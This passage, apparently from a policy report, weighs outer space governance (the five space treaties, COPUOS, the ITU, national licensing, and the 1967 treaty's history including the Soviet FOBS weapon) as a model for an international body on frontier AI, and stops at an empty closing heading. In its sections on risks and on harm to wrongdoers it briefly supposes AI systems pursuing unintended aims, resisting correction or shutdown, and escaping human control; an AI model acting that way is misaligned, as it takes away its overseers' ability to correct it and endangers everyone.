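# Outer space governance as a model for international institutions on advanced AI

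## How space is governed, and what an AI institution would have to do

Outer space governance is the set of treaties, committees, registers and national laws through which states regulate what they and their companies do in space. Most of its core law dates from the two decades after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, so space technology was dual-use from the start, meaning that it had both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Advanced artificial intelligence is also dual-use, which is why some writers on AI policy propose the space institutions as a model for an international AI body. Others doubt the comparison.

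No single organisation governs space. States wrote the basic rules into treaties, assigned peaceful uses to one committee and weapons to another forum, and left radio signals to a technical agency that predates spaceflight. National governments grant permission to launch or operate anything in space.

### The five treaties

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets the basic rules, and four later agreements deal with particular subjects.

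| Treaty | Opened for signature | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Basic rules for what states may do in space | 118 |
| Rescue Agreement | 1968 | Help for astronauts in distress; return of astronauts and of fallen space objects | 100 |
| Liability Convention | 1972 | Compensation for damage that space objects cause, on Earth or in space | 100 |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | Duty to report launched objects to the United Nations | 76 |
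| Moon Agreement | 1979 | Status and use of the Moon and its resources | 17 |

The figures come from UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), which is current to 1 January 2025. The Outer Space Treaty figure adds Latvia and Malaysia to the 116 parties in that count, because both joined later in 2025, according to the entry *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

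A party is a state that has accepted a treaty as binding, usually by ratifying it. Signing a treaty does not by itself make a state a party. Howells (2024), in *What is the Outer Space Treaty?*, counted 22 states that had signed the Outer Space Treaty without becoming parties. A treaty also needs time to take effect. According to UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020), the UN General Assembly adopted the text of the Outer Space Treaty in December 1966, states could sign it from January 1967, and it entered into force that October. The Moon Agreement did not enter into force until July 1984, so some accounts give it that date.

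These agreements repeatedly use the term "launching state" for a state that launches an object, procures the launch of one, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A launching state can be liable for damage the object causes. Several states can be launching states for the same satellite.

### The committees and their secretariat

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) developed the treaties. The General Assembly created it as a temporary body in 1958 and made it permanent in 1959. According to UNOOSA's *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), its mandate is to review international cooperation, identify space activities the UN could undertake, encourage research and the exchange of information, and study legal problems. A Scientific and Technical Subcommittee and a Legal Subcommittee do much of the detailed work. They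 report to the full Committee, which reports to the General Assembly through the Assembly's Fourth Committee.

COPUOS has made decisions by consensus since March 1962. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, describes this as "100 percent agreement", so a single objecting member can hold up a text. The Committee began with 18 members and by mid-2026 had 110, along with 62 permanent observers such as scientific unions, industry associations and other international organisations. Membership is separate from being a party to the treaties. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a non-governmental organisation that works on space policy, found that 86 states were both members of COPUOS and parties to the Outer Space Treaty, while 18 had joined only the Committee and 30 only the treaty.

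Besides treaties, COPUOS produces soft law, which means written guidelines or norms that states accept without being legally bound by them. Examples include its 2007 guidelines on limiting space debris and its 2019 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities.

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, UNOOSA, is the secretariat of COPUOS. According to its own *Roles and Responsibilities*, it offers training and helps countries draft national space laws and use satellite imagery and other space data to prevent and manage disasters. It also keeps the UN Register, the public list of objects launched into space, which connects each object with the country responsible for it. States fill in the entries. UNOOSA does not license or inspect satellites.

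Weapons are mainly handled in a different forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 member states, including the nuclear powers, and also works by consensus. A special session of the General Assembly recognised it in 1978 as the world's single multilateral forum for negotiating disarmament. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Conference and its predecessors negotiated the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and "prevention of an arms race in outer space" has been on its agenda since at least 1997. The General Assembly splits the work in the same way, with its First Committee handling disarmament and its Fourth Committee handling peaceful uses of space. The two committees hold joint panel discussions on space security.

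### Orbits, signals and launches

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. A few hundred kilometres up, in what engineers call low Earth orbit, this takes a speed of about 7.7 kilometres per second, and one circuit lasts roughly an hour and a half. Higher orbits are slower. For a circular orbit at distance r from the centre of the Earth, the time for one circuit is

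T = 2π √(r³ / GM)

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth. An operator who picks a height has therefore also picked a period.

The formula allows only one distance at which a satellite circles the Earth in 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once. That distance is about 42,160 kilometres from the Earth's centre, or 35,790 kilometres above the surface. A satellite at that height that travels eastward over the equator appears to stay still in the sky. This is the geostationary orbit. A dish on the ground can point at such a satellite for years without moving, and one satellite can serve about a third of the planet, so the orbit was the obvious place for television and long-distance telephone links.

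The ring is about 265,000 kilometres around, which leaves plenty of room for satellites but limited room for their signals. A dish collects radio waves from a narrow cone of sky whose width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the dish. For a one-metre dish at 12 gigahertz, a common television frequency with a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, the cone is about 1.75 degrees wide. If two satellites closer together than that send on the same frequency to the same area, the dish picks up both and the receiver may be unable to separate them. With a spacing of two degrees, the whole ring has 180 positions for a given frequency, and any one country can use only those above its horizon. Larger dishes, tightly aimed beams and the use of different frequencies from the same position make room for more satellites, but not an unlimited number.

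When Colombia, which lies on the equator beneath the geostationary orbit, ratified the Outer Space Treaty in 2024, it declared that the segment of the orbit "corresponding to Colombia" was part of its territory. The Dutch government's treaty database lists objections from ten states, including the United States and Russia, most of which argue that the treaty rules out national claims to any part of space.

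Satellites in low orbit raise a different problem because they move across the sky. Each covers a small area for a few minutes, so a continuous service needs many of them, called a constellation. When one passes between a ground dish and a geostationary satellite, its signals can interfere with the geostationary service. The ITU therefore limits how strong the lower satellites' signals may be.

A launch is hard to hide. A large rocket burns for several minutes, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect its hot plume from tens of thousands of kilometres away. Launch sites are big, fixed installations that other states can photograph from orbit. Once in orbit, the payload follows a predictable path, so ground radars can find it again on later passes. In low orbit, they can track objects as small as about ten centimetres across. Observers can therefore tell that something has gone up and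 where it is, but they learn much less about what it is for.

### The ITU and the national licensing authorities

Radio waves cross borders, so states needed rules for sharing frequencies before anyone had launched a satellite. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, administers those rules and now also the sharing of the orbits tied to the frequencies. Its membership is nearly universal. UNOOSA counted 194 parties to the ITU's founding agreement, far more than any space treaty has.

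The ITU's constitution describes radio frequencies and their associated orbits as "limited natural resources", which states must use efficiently and in a way that gives all countries equitable access. It also obliges members not to cause harmful interference to one another. The working rules are in the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that governments revise about every four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference (Vallet, 2022, *Overview of Space Services and Regulatory Framework*). The Regulations divide the radio spectrum from 8.3 kilohertz to 3,000 gigahertz into bands and allocate each band to one or more of about forty kinds of service. Where two services share a band, one may have primary status and the other secondary. The secondary service must not disturb the primary one and cannot claim protection from it.

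The ITU also keeps the Master Register, a list of frequency assignments. An entry protects its holder against interference from later users, because other governments must take it into account when making their own assignments. Governments obtain entries by filing for them, mostly first come, first served, though the ITU reserves some capacity for every country. The Master Register is easy to confuse with the UN Register, UNOOSA's list of launched objects, but it records rights to use frequencies, and a government can begin the filing process years before it has a satellite.

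Companies apply to their national regulator, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States or Ofcom in the United Kingdom, rather than filing with the ITU themselves. SatNews (2026) notes that licensing remains a sovereign matter for these bodies. The national administration assigns the frequencies, negotiates with other administrations whose systems might suffer interference, and sends the data to the ITU. According to the ITU's guide to its radio framework for space services, the administration then keeps "continuing responsibility" for the network, whether the operator is public or private. Launches need separate permission, which the Federal Aviation Administration grants in the United States.

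Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, writes that the ITU coordinates satellites but does not authorise them. The rest of the system works in much the same way. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for what their companies do in space, and they meet that duty through domestic law. An international rule constrains a private satellite operator only if a government writes it into a licence and enforces it.

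### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by a small number of developers. General-purpose means that one model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry without being built separately for each task.

Such a model is a very large mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers in it. These numbers are the model weights. At the start they are random. During training, a computer shows the model a stretch of text with the next piece missing, compares the model's prediction with the real continuation, and computes an error L. It then shifts each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

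w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w measures how much the error changes when that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers and successfully completed tasks. No one writes the model's abilities in by hand, and developers find out much of what a model can do only by testing it afterwards.

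The finished weights are a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it by further training, or pass it on. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models and then have no practical way to recall the copies.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in the main phase of training by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of text, then by six. For each piece of text, the model uses about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second,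 would take a little over a hundred days. Once the model is trained, each answer takes far fewer operations, but the total grows with the number of users.

Costs on this scale keep the number of frontier developers small, and most of them are American or Chinese companies. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, though Google and a few others design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China is building a separate supply chain around Huawei.

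### Why states are asked to coordinate, and on what

Calls for international coordination on AI usually start from risks that one government cannot handle within its own borders. The simplest case is misuse. A criminal or a hostile state could use a capable model to break into computer systems or help make a biological weapon, and the victims may live far from the developer. Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot reliably correct it or shut it down.

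Racing makes both worse. A developer who spends six months on safety tests may lose the market, and a government that insists on the tests may fear that a rival state will gain a military lead. Each might want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first. The remaining concern is unequal access to the benefits. If a few companies in two countries hold the best models and most of the compute, other countries depend on those companies for a technology that may matter to their health services, economies and defence.

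Proposals for an international AI institution combine several functions in different ways, and one body need not perform them all.

- Setting limits. States agree on what nobody may do, or may do only under conditions. A limit could apply to a use of AI, to the compute in a training run, or to the release of a model that has not passed certain tests.
- Checking compliance. Arms control specialists call this verification, the means by which parties to an agreement find out whether the others keep it. It can rely on inspectors, on reports from the parties, or on national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and sensors.
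- Registering systems. A register records who is responsible for what. For AI the entries might be models, large training runs or data centres, and the designers would have to decide who fills them in and who may read them.
- Sharing access. This could mean access to finished models, to compute, or to the training and expertise that a country needs in order to use either.
- Building scientific agreement. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a system is will have trouble agreeing on rules for it.

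The last function has the closest precedents outside space. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, which would convene experts to assess what is known, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate and the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel does for the ozone layer. The commission would examine, among other subjects, how regulation affects innovation, how benefits are distributed, and what dual-use capabilities advanced systems have and how to manage them.

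## Judging whether the comparison with space fits AI

The best-known advocate of the comparison is Verity Harding. She was the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge University. She made the argument in a short essay in 2020 and extended it in a book in 2024.

### Harding's case

In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) points out that states signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, at the height of the Cold War and before anyone had landed on the Moon. Harding uses the treaty to answer the many people in AI who doubt that rival powers could agree today even on general principles. Harding argues that the period was at least as dangerous as the present and the future of space technology just as uncertain, yet rivals still agreed.

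Harding also attributes the negotiators' success to the treaty's limited scope, which she calls "a feature and not a flaw". The treaty is short, and the negotiators did not try to foresee everything. If they had held out for a complete code, they might have had nothing in place when Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Instead, they had a foundation on which others could build.

She does not think the treaty is adequate now. She lists private satellite companies, space debris and military plans in the United States and Britain as problems it cannot help with, and she expects that it will not last as a framework. She writes that the drafters never imagined that the technology would become so cheap or that companies could afford it. This concedes slightly too much. The American telephone company AT&T had its own satellite, Telstar, in orbit by 1962, and the treaty makes states responsible for what their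 companies do, so the drafters did foresee private activity, but not its scale.

The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty was a strategically calculated move* also defends the treaty's limited scope, treating its open wording as deliberate. But according to The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026), the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon told a symposium in October that the text cannot settle disputes over lunar territory or orbital debris. Both views can be right, since vague wording can help rivals agree to a treaty and still let them interpret it differently later.

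In her 2024 book *AI Needs You*, Harding compares AI to the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet, and rejects the more common comparison with the atomic bomb. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, noted in its review that she applies the lesson of the Outer Space Treaty to lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. These weapons are a much narrower subject than frontier AI as a whole.

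She has continued to make this argument. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from her project, includes her view that competition between nations over AI is inevitable but that calling it an arms race makes cooperation harder. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes her urging policymakers to think of the Space Race instead, and saying that AI has no "finish line". That remark is hard to reconcile with her essay, which treats the Moon landing as the event that negotiators managed to act before. Without such an event, it is hard to know whether an AI agreement signed now would be early, as the 1967 space treaty was, or late. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised a similar worry in 2020, telling Quartz that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, were already everywhere. He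 also expected any first set of rules to be partly wrong, so he wanted a standing body that could revise them.

### The objections and what Harding can answer

Chesterman (2025) reviews Harding's book in *Silicon Sovereigns* and finds space a curious example for an argument about public participation. Harding describes AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, as "a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman, a law professor, replies that neither field was ever blank, and points to customary law as one source of rules for space. Harding could drop the phrase without weakening the argument much. Existing law probably made the 1967 Outer Space Treaty easier to reach, because negotiators could write down principles that states already accepted.

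Chesterman also observes that private interests now drive space exploration, and that the American programme is dominated by Elon Musk, who is also a leading figure in AI. Harding had acknowledged much of this in 2020. It does not affect her claim about what governments achieved in 1967, but it weakens the inference from space to AI, because companies already held most of the leading AI models when she wrote the book.

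Chesterman also objects that the account relies on great leaders, namely Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. If exceptional leadership produced the treaty, the precedent is useful only when such leaders are in office, and he saw little hope of that in Donald Trump's second term. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, partly answers this objection to Harding's account. It shows that the hope of keeping space free of earthly conflict was widespread in the 1950s and 1960s, well beyond the White House, so the presidents may have been following a public mood as much as creating one. That mood faded soon after the Moon landing, which somewhat supports Harding's point about signing early.

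Two astronomers, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), are harsher, arguing in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the space institutions of the Cold War no longer do the job states built them for. The treaty has weak enforcement and no mechanism that can settle disputes definitively, so it depends on goodwill, which they think is running out. They compare it to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They add that the treaty's negotiators excluded developing countries and Indigenous nations, and that states increasingly turn to agreements outside the treaty.

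Events since their paper have added to the strain. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary disclosed that the United States has weapons in orbit. *The U.S. Has Weapons in Space. Now What?* (O'Meara, 2026) describes this as the first public acknowledgement of its kind. The Secretary gave no details, but outside experts guess that the weapons are radio jammers. If so, they do not breach the treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, though the wider hope of a peaceful space may be failing.

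Barentine and Venkatesan nevertheless call the treaty "our best option to date", which puts them closer to Harding than their title suggests. She can accept nearly all their evidence, since she never claimed that an early, modest agreement would last sixty years without revision. Her argument is weaker at explaining why rivals agree. One agreement between bitter rivals refutes the claim that they never agree, but it doesn't show how likely the next agreement is, or whether the Cold War powers signed because of good leadership, public hope or a calculation that they were giving up very little.

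Other examples of cooperation are only weak evidence that states could agree on AI. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites recent treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation as proof that states still cooperate in a fragmented world. Neither treaty required the great powers to restrain a technology they were racing each other to develop. Analysts at Chatham House, a London research institute, consider enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both leading powers at present. Washington does not want to constrain its own industry by treaty, and Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

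### What analogies are good for

Similar disputes appear throughout the literature on AI governance, mostly about nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Critics usually object that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is software, changes fast, and is controlled by private firms, and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that writers use the analogy for purposes that do not require a close match. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry, such as deterrence, and widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. It also provides warnings, which may be its most dependable use, since people can still learn about governing software from an institution that worked for uranium but would fail for software.

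Hatz also notes that nobody can observe what would have happened without a given treaty, and that a single case is not enough to distinguish what caused a success from what merely accompanied it. This weakness applies equally to space.

In *International AI Institutions*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sort 49 proposals into seven models, ranging from scientific bodies to agencies that enforce restrictions. They place Harding's use of the Outer Space Treaty under political consensus-building and norm-setting, which seems right, since the treaty created no inspectorate or agency. They warn that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing institutions rather than found new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements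 to treaties.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) concludes that the choice of analogy matters less than the functions AI governance needs, such as managing severe risks, setting common standards, building scientific agreement and widening access. The company, which develops and sells AI, invited experts on civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance to write case studies, none of which covered a space institution. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) takes a similar view of national rules, arguing that governments can cooperate if their different mechanisms give equivalent protection.

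Comparing functions is an improvement, because one part of the space system may work well while another fails. But this approach can leave out the conditions a function depends on, and the function transfers only if those conditions also hold for AI. Aviation, space and AI may all need a register, for example, but a register may work for satellites because anyone with a radar can see them.

### Space in 1967 and AI in late 2026

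| Feature | Space in 1967 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Two large national programmes and one small one | A few companies can build leading models; many more people can run published ones |
| Control | Governments, with companies mostly as contractors | Companies, under national law |
| Visibility | Rivals can detect launches and track satellites | Large data centres are visible; what runs inside them is not |
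| Cost of entry | Rockets, launch sites and tracking stations | High for training, low for using published weights |
| Copying | Years of engineering | A file transfer |
| Speed of change | Years between milestones | Months between leading models |
| Harm to the wrongdoer | Often high | Usually low |

Barentine and Venkatesan write that the Soviet Union and the United States were the only launching states when negotiators framed the treaty. France had in fact put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket in November 1965, but only the two superpowers' consent really mattered. Each also controlled the programme it was agreeing to restrict. An American or Chinese negotiator on AI would have to bind companies as well. Chesterman cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models the index tracked. The number of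 countries may grow too. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that defence spending and the wish for technological independence could soon challenge the view that AI is a two-country race.

The comparison with space only partly holds for visibility. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but the building looks much the same whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hatz reports that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some doubt that inspectors could check software as they check nuclear material. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification, is more hopeful, provided that the checks focus on chips, which are physical objects.

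The high cost of developing advanced AI supports the comparison with space, but the ease of copying it weakens the comparison. In 1966 NASA, the American space agency, received more than 4 percent of the federal budget, which few states could have afforded. Training a frontier model is also expensive. Using ten thousand chips for a little over a hundred days takes about 25 million chip-hours, which would cost 50 million dollars at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour. The largest runs cost many times more, and these figures exclude salaries and failed experiments.

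Someone who only wants to use the result can skip all of that if the developer publishes the weights. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of 400 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second the transfer takes

400 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 3,200 seconds

or a little under an hour, and a single server with eight AI chips can then run the model. A state that stole the drawings of a Moon rocket would still have had to build the rocket.

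As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, also trail the strongest public models by only months. After Sputnik, by contrast, France needed eight years to reach orbit with its own rocket, China and Japan twelve, and India more than twenty. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty therefore had time to become established before many other countries could test it, while a limit that bound only today's leading AI developers might be out of date within a year. Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that Chinese open models help China shape technical standards and reduce reliance on American technology, so Beijing would lose some of these benefits by restricting them. In a 2024 report for the US government, however, the company Gladstone AI recommended a ban on publishing frontier weights. Releasing weights has no parallel in the space treaties, and Hatz notes that it has no direct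 nuclear parallel either and could undermine controls on chips.

Scott adds that the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, whereas AI develops continuously and across the whole economy. AI is also developing much faster. The Outer Space Treaty came ten years after Sputnik. As of late 2026, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is less than ten years old.

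The last row of the table may matter most. A state that behaves recklessly in orbit damages a place it uses itself. In July 1962, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Electrons from the blast stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and disabled several satellites, including American ones. Debris and radio interference can also harm whoever causes them. Most misuse of AI does not harm those responsible in this way. A government can use a model to break into a rival's networks without harming its own, and a developer who cuts testing short may win customers while strangers bear the risk.

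There are exceptions. Criminals can turn a published model against the country that produced it, and a system that escaped human control could endanger its developer along with everyone else. But fear of losing control restrains only those who think it likely. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the nuclear superpowers agreed to limit the spread of weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other, and that governments have no comparable shared understanding of AI.

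In several of these respects, AI looks more like space today than space in 1967. Launches have become cheaper, and more states take part. According to an explainer from Harvard's Belfer Center, commercial space companies have become as powerful as governments. Sandler finds that cooperation has withered since the original Space Race while activity has grown. The recent record of the space institutions, including their failures, is therefore often better evidence about AI governance than the signing of the treaty Harding admires.

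### Four questions for any precedent

Anyone who wants to use a space mechanism as a model for AI can put four questions to it.

1. **Did it change behaviour?** States sometimes promise not to do things they never meant to do. Better evidence is a state or company that gave up a plan, or accepted a cost, because of the mechanism.
2. **What condition made it do so?** The answer might be that cheating was easy to see, that it hurt the cheater, or that governments controlled everyone able to cheat.
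3. **Does that condition hold for AI?** It may hold for one part of the technology and fail for another. Large data centres are few and visible, for instance, while copies of published weights are neither.
4. **Did it ever come under strain?** A rule that nobody had a strong reason to break may still be a good rule, but its survival reveals little about how it would fare between companies and governments that expect a large advantage from breaking it.

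## When to sign and what to prohibit: the 1967 treaty

The Outer Space Treaty was the last of several agreements the superpowers reached between 1963 and 1967. The first followed a series of nuclear explosions in space. Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962, had a yield of about 1.4 megatons, roughly a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The radiation it left behind shortened the lives of Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, and AT&T's Telstar, launched the following day. The Soviet Union exploded its own bombs high above Kazakhstan that autumn.

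### From the test ban to the signing

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the negotiators could make no further progress on them, according to an official history held by the LBJ Library (2025). Moscow then withdrew an earlier offer to allow two or three inspections.

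Disagreement over inspection could have blocked a ban on weapons in orbit too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that in September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the US State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspectors. Garthoff replied that Washington would not insist on them, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, quickly proposed a joint declaration. The UN General Assembly then adopted two texts, neither of them legally binding. Resolution 1884, adopted in October, called on states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A declaration of principles, adopted in December, ruled out national claims to territory in space and made states responsible for damage their spacecraft cause.

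The United States sought a binding treaty because a Moon landing was approaching. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, State Department lawyers feared that astronauts might land before states had agreed to ban territorial claims. The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon in early 1966, President Johnson proposed a treaty in May, and the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts on 16 June.

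The American and Soviet drafts were so similar that Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, later estimated that the two sides agreed on 80 percent at the start. Both drafts borrowed heavily from the earlier resolutions and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States soon accepted the Soviet preference for covering all of space because this didn't interfere with any American plans.

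Access was harder to settle. The Americans wanted the right to enter any base on the Moon at any time, while the Soviets would allow only reciprocal visits. The Soviets also demanded that any country letting one power track satellites from its territory let the other do the same. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the Americans, objected. In the autumn the Soviets dropped this demand, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits to Moon bases with advance notice. The superpowers and Britain signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0.

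### What Articles IV and II forbid

The first paragraph of Article IV prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space "in any other manner". The last phrase covers, for example, a bomb in orbit around the Sun. Weapons of mass destruction usually include chemical and biological weapons.

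The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, fortifications and manoeuvres there, and tests of any weapon, including conventional ones. Military personnel may still take part in peaceful work, so Buzz Aldrin, an Air Force officer, could walk on the Moon in 1969.

These stricter rules do not apply to the Earth's orbits, and the article does not restrict the superpowers' main military uses of space. Long-range missiles remain legal because they pass through space on the way to a target but do not normally enter orbit. Reconnaissance satellites, on which both sides relied, also remain legal. The ban does not cover conventional weapons in orbit either. American officials had noticed the same gap in the 1963 resolution. A memo since released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, calls it a "latent loophole"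 and advises against drawing attention to it.

Article II rules out "national appropriation" of space. As Howells summarises it, a state cannot acquire territory by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A flag or a base on the Moon gives its owner no title to the ground. The article does not settle whether someone may own the minerals they dig up. The United States and the Soviet Union both later upheld a right to exploit them.

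Timing probably made the ban on territorial claims easier to agree on. Seven countries had already claimed parts of Antarctica by 1959, so the Antarctic Treaty could only freeze their claims. No country had claimed any of the Moon by 1966, and neither superpower could be sure of landing first. By renouncing claims, each gave up territory it might have gained but protected itself in case the other landed first.

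### The fractional orbital bombardment system

Two days before the signing, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, the Soviet military successfully tested a weapon that came very close to what Article IV forbids. The Americans named it the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), and the US defence secretary described it that November (McNamara 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*).

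An ordinary long-range missile flew in an arc that peaked at about 800 miles. FOBS put its warhead into an orbit only about 100 miles up. Before the warhead completed a circuit, a rocket slowed it so that it dropped towards the target. The low path took it beneath the coverage of some American warning radars. Defenders could not tell where it would land until the braking rocket fired, about three minutes and 500 miles from impact.

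To gain this surprise, the attacker had to accept a fraction of the rocket's usual payload, because reaching orbit took extra power. The warhead was also too inaccurate to destroy missiles in their silos. McNamara thought the Soviets wanted to catch American bombers on the ground at some forty bases. He said new over-the-horizon radars would restore about fifteen minutes of warning.

Whether FOBS broke the treaty depends on what counts as placing something in orbit. The FOBS warhead reached orbital speed, and without the braking rocket it would have kept circling the Earth. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on declassified records, lists McNamara's reasons for finding no breach: the test vehicles carried no nuclear warhead, they came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not prohibit development.

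The tests carried no warhead, and that was enough to make them legal under the treaty. The argument about incomplete orbits is much weaker. State Department officials objected privately that nothing in the treaty limited the ban to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The department later argued that even an armed test would have been allowed, because the treaty was aimed at bombs that stay in orbit. But McNamara told reporters that sending the weapon around the Earth several times before firing the rocket would violate the treaty.

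According to The Space Review, this reading was based more on diplomacy than on the text. Johnson needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to him. American officials had also expected the argument, since another paper released by the NRO predicted that Moscow would call its orbital rockets compatible with the 1963 resolution. The Soviet Union kept FOBS in service until the early 1980s but never put a nuclear warhead into orbit.

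The precedent still held in 2018. When President Putin presented a missile that could apparently attack by a similar route, the United States accused Russia of breaching the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, not the 1967 treaty. More recent work on such weapons in Russia and China has reopened the question, according to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*.

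### Why the rivals signed

Historians disagree about how much the superpowers gave up. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that Hal Brands sees the treaty as part of a successful campaign by Johnson against the arms race, one that made later, larger agreements possible. Walter McDougall calls the treaty's attempt to keep weapons out of space "all show and no substance". Many scholars think neither side would have signed if weapons in space had been practical.

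Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics. A bomb 300 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, and the Earth turns beneath it in the meantime by

360° × 90 minutes ÷ 1,436 minutes ≈ 23°

An orbiting bomb crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres further west on each pass, so it comes within easy reach of a given target only about twice a day. A land-based missile can be launched at any hour and arrive in about thirty minutes. A useful orbital force would need many bombs. An American memo of December 1966 recognised this, concluding that a single bomb would not upset the strategic balance and that a large programme would be very hard to hide. The United States had already considered its own fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) and rejected it as no improvement on the weapons it had.

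Bombs in orbit did have some value, though. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the 1963 agreement to allow nuclear interceptors in orbit that would attack incoming missiles. When the *New York Times* reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning such a system, the State Department concluded internally that the treaty would forbid it. Orbiting bombs could also frighten the public even if they were poor weapons. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the Kennedy administration pursued the 1963 agreement to avoid the political problems of Soviet warheads passing overhead.

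The low military value of orbital bombs probably made the ban possible, and good diplomacy turned that possibility into a treaty. Garthoff removed the obstacle of inspection, and Johnson pressed for a treaty before the Moon landing. But both governments became much less flexible whenever a clause threatened something they valued. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. Neither side gave up its missiles or spy satellites, and the Soviets kept testing FOBS.

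The evidence that the treaty changed behaviour is therefore modest. The treaty ruled out an option that some American officers wanted, but nobody can show that either government would otherwise have put large numbers of bombs in space.

### AI bans that would cost little

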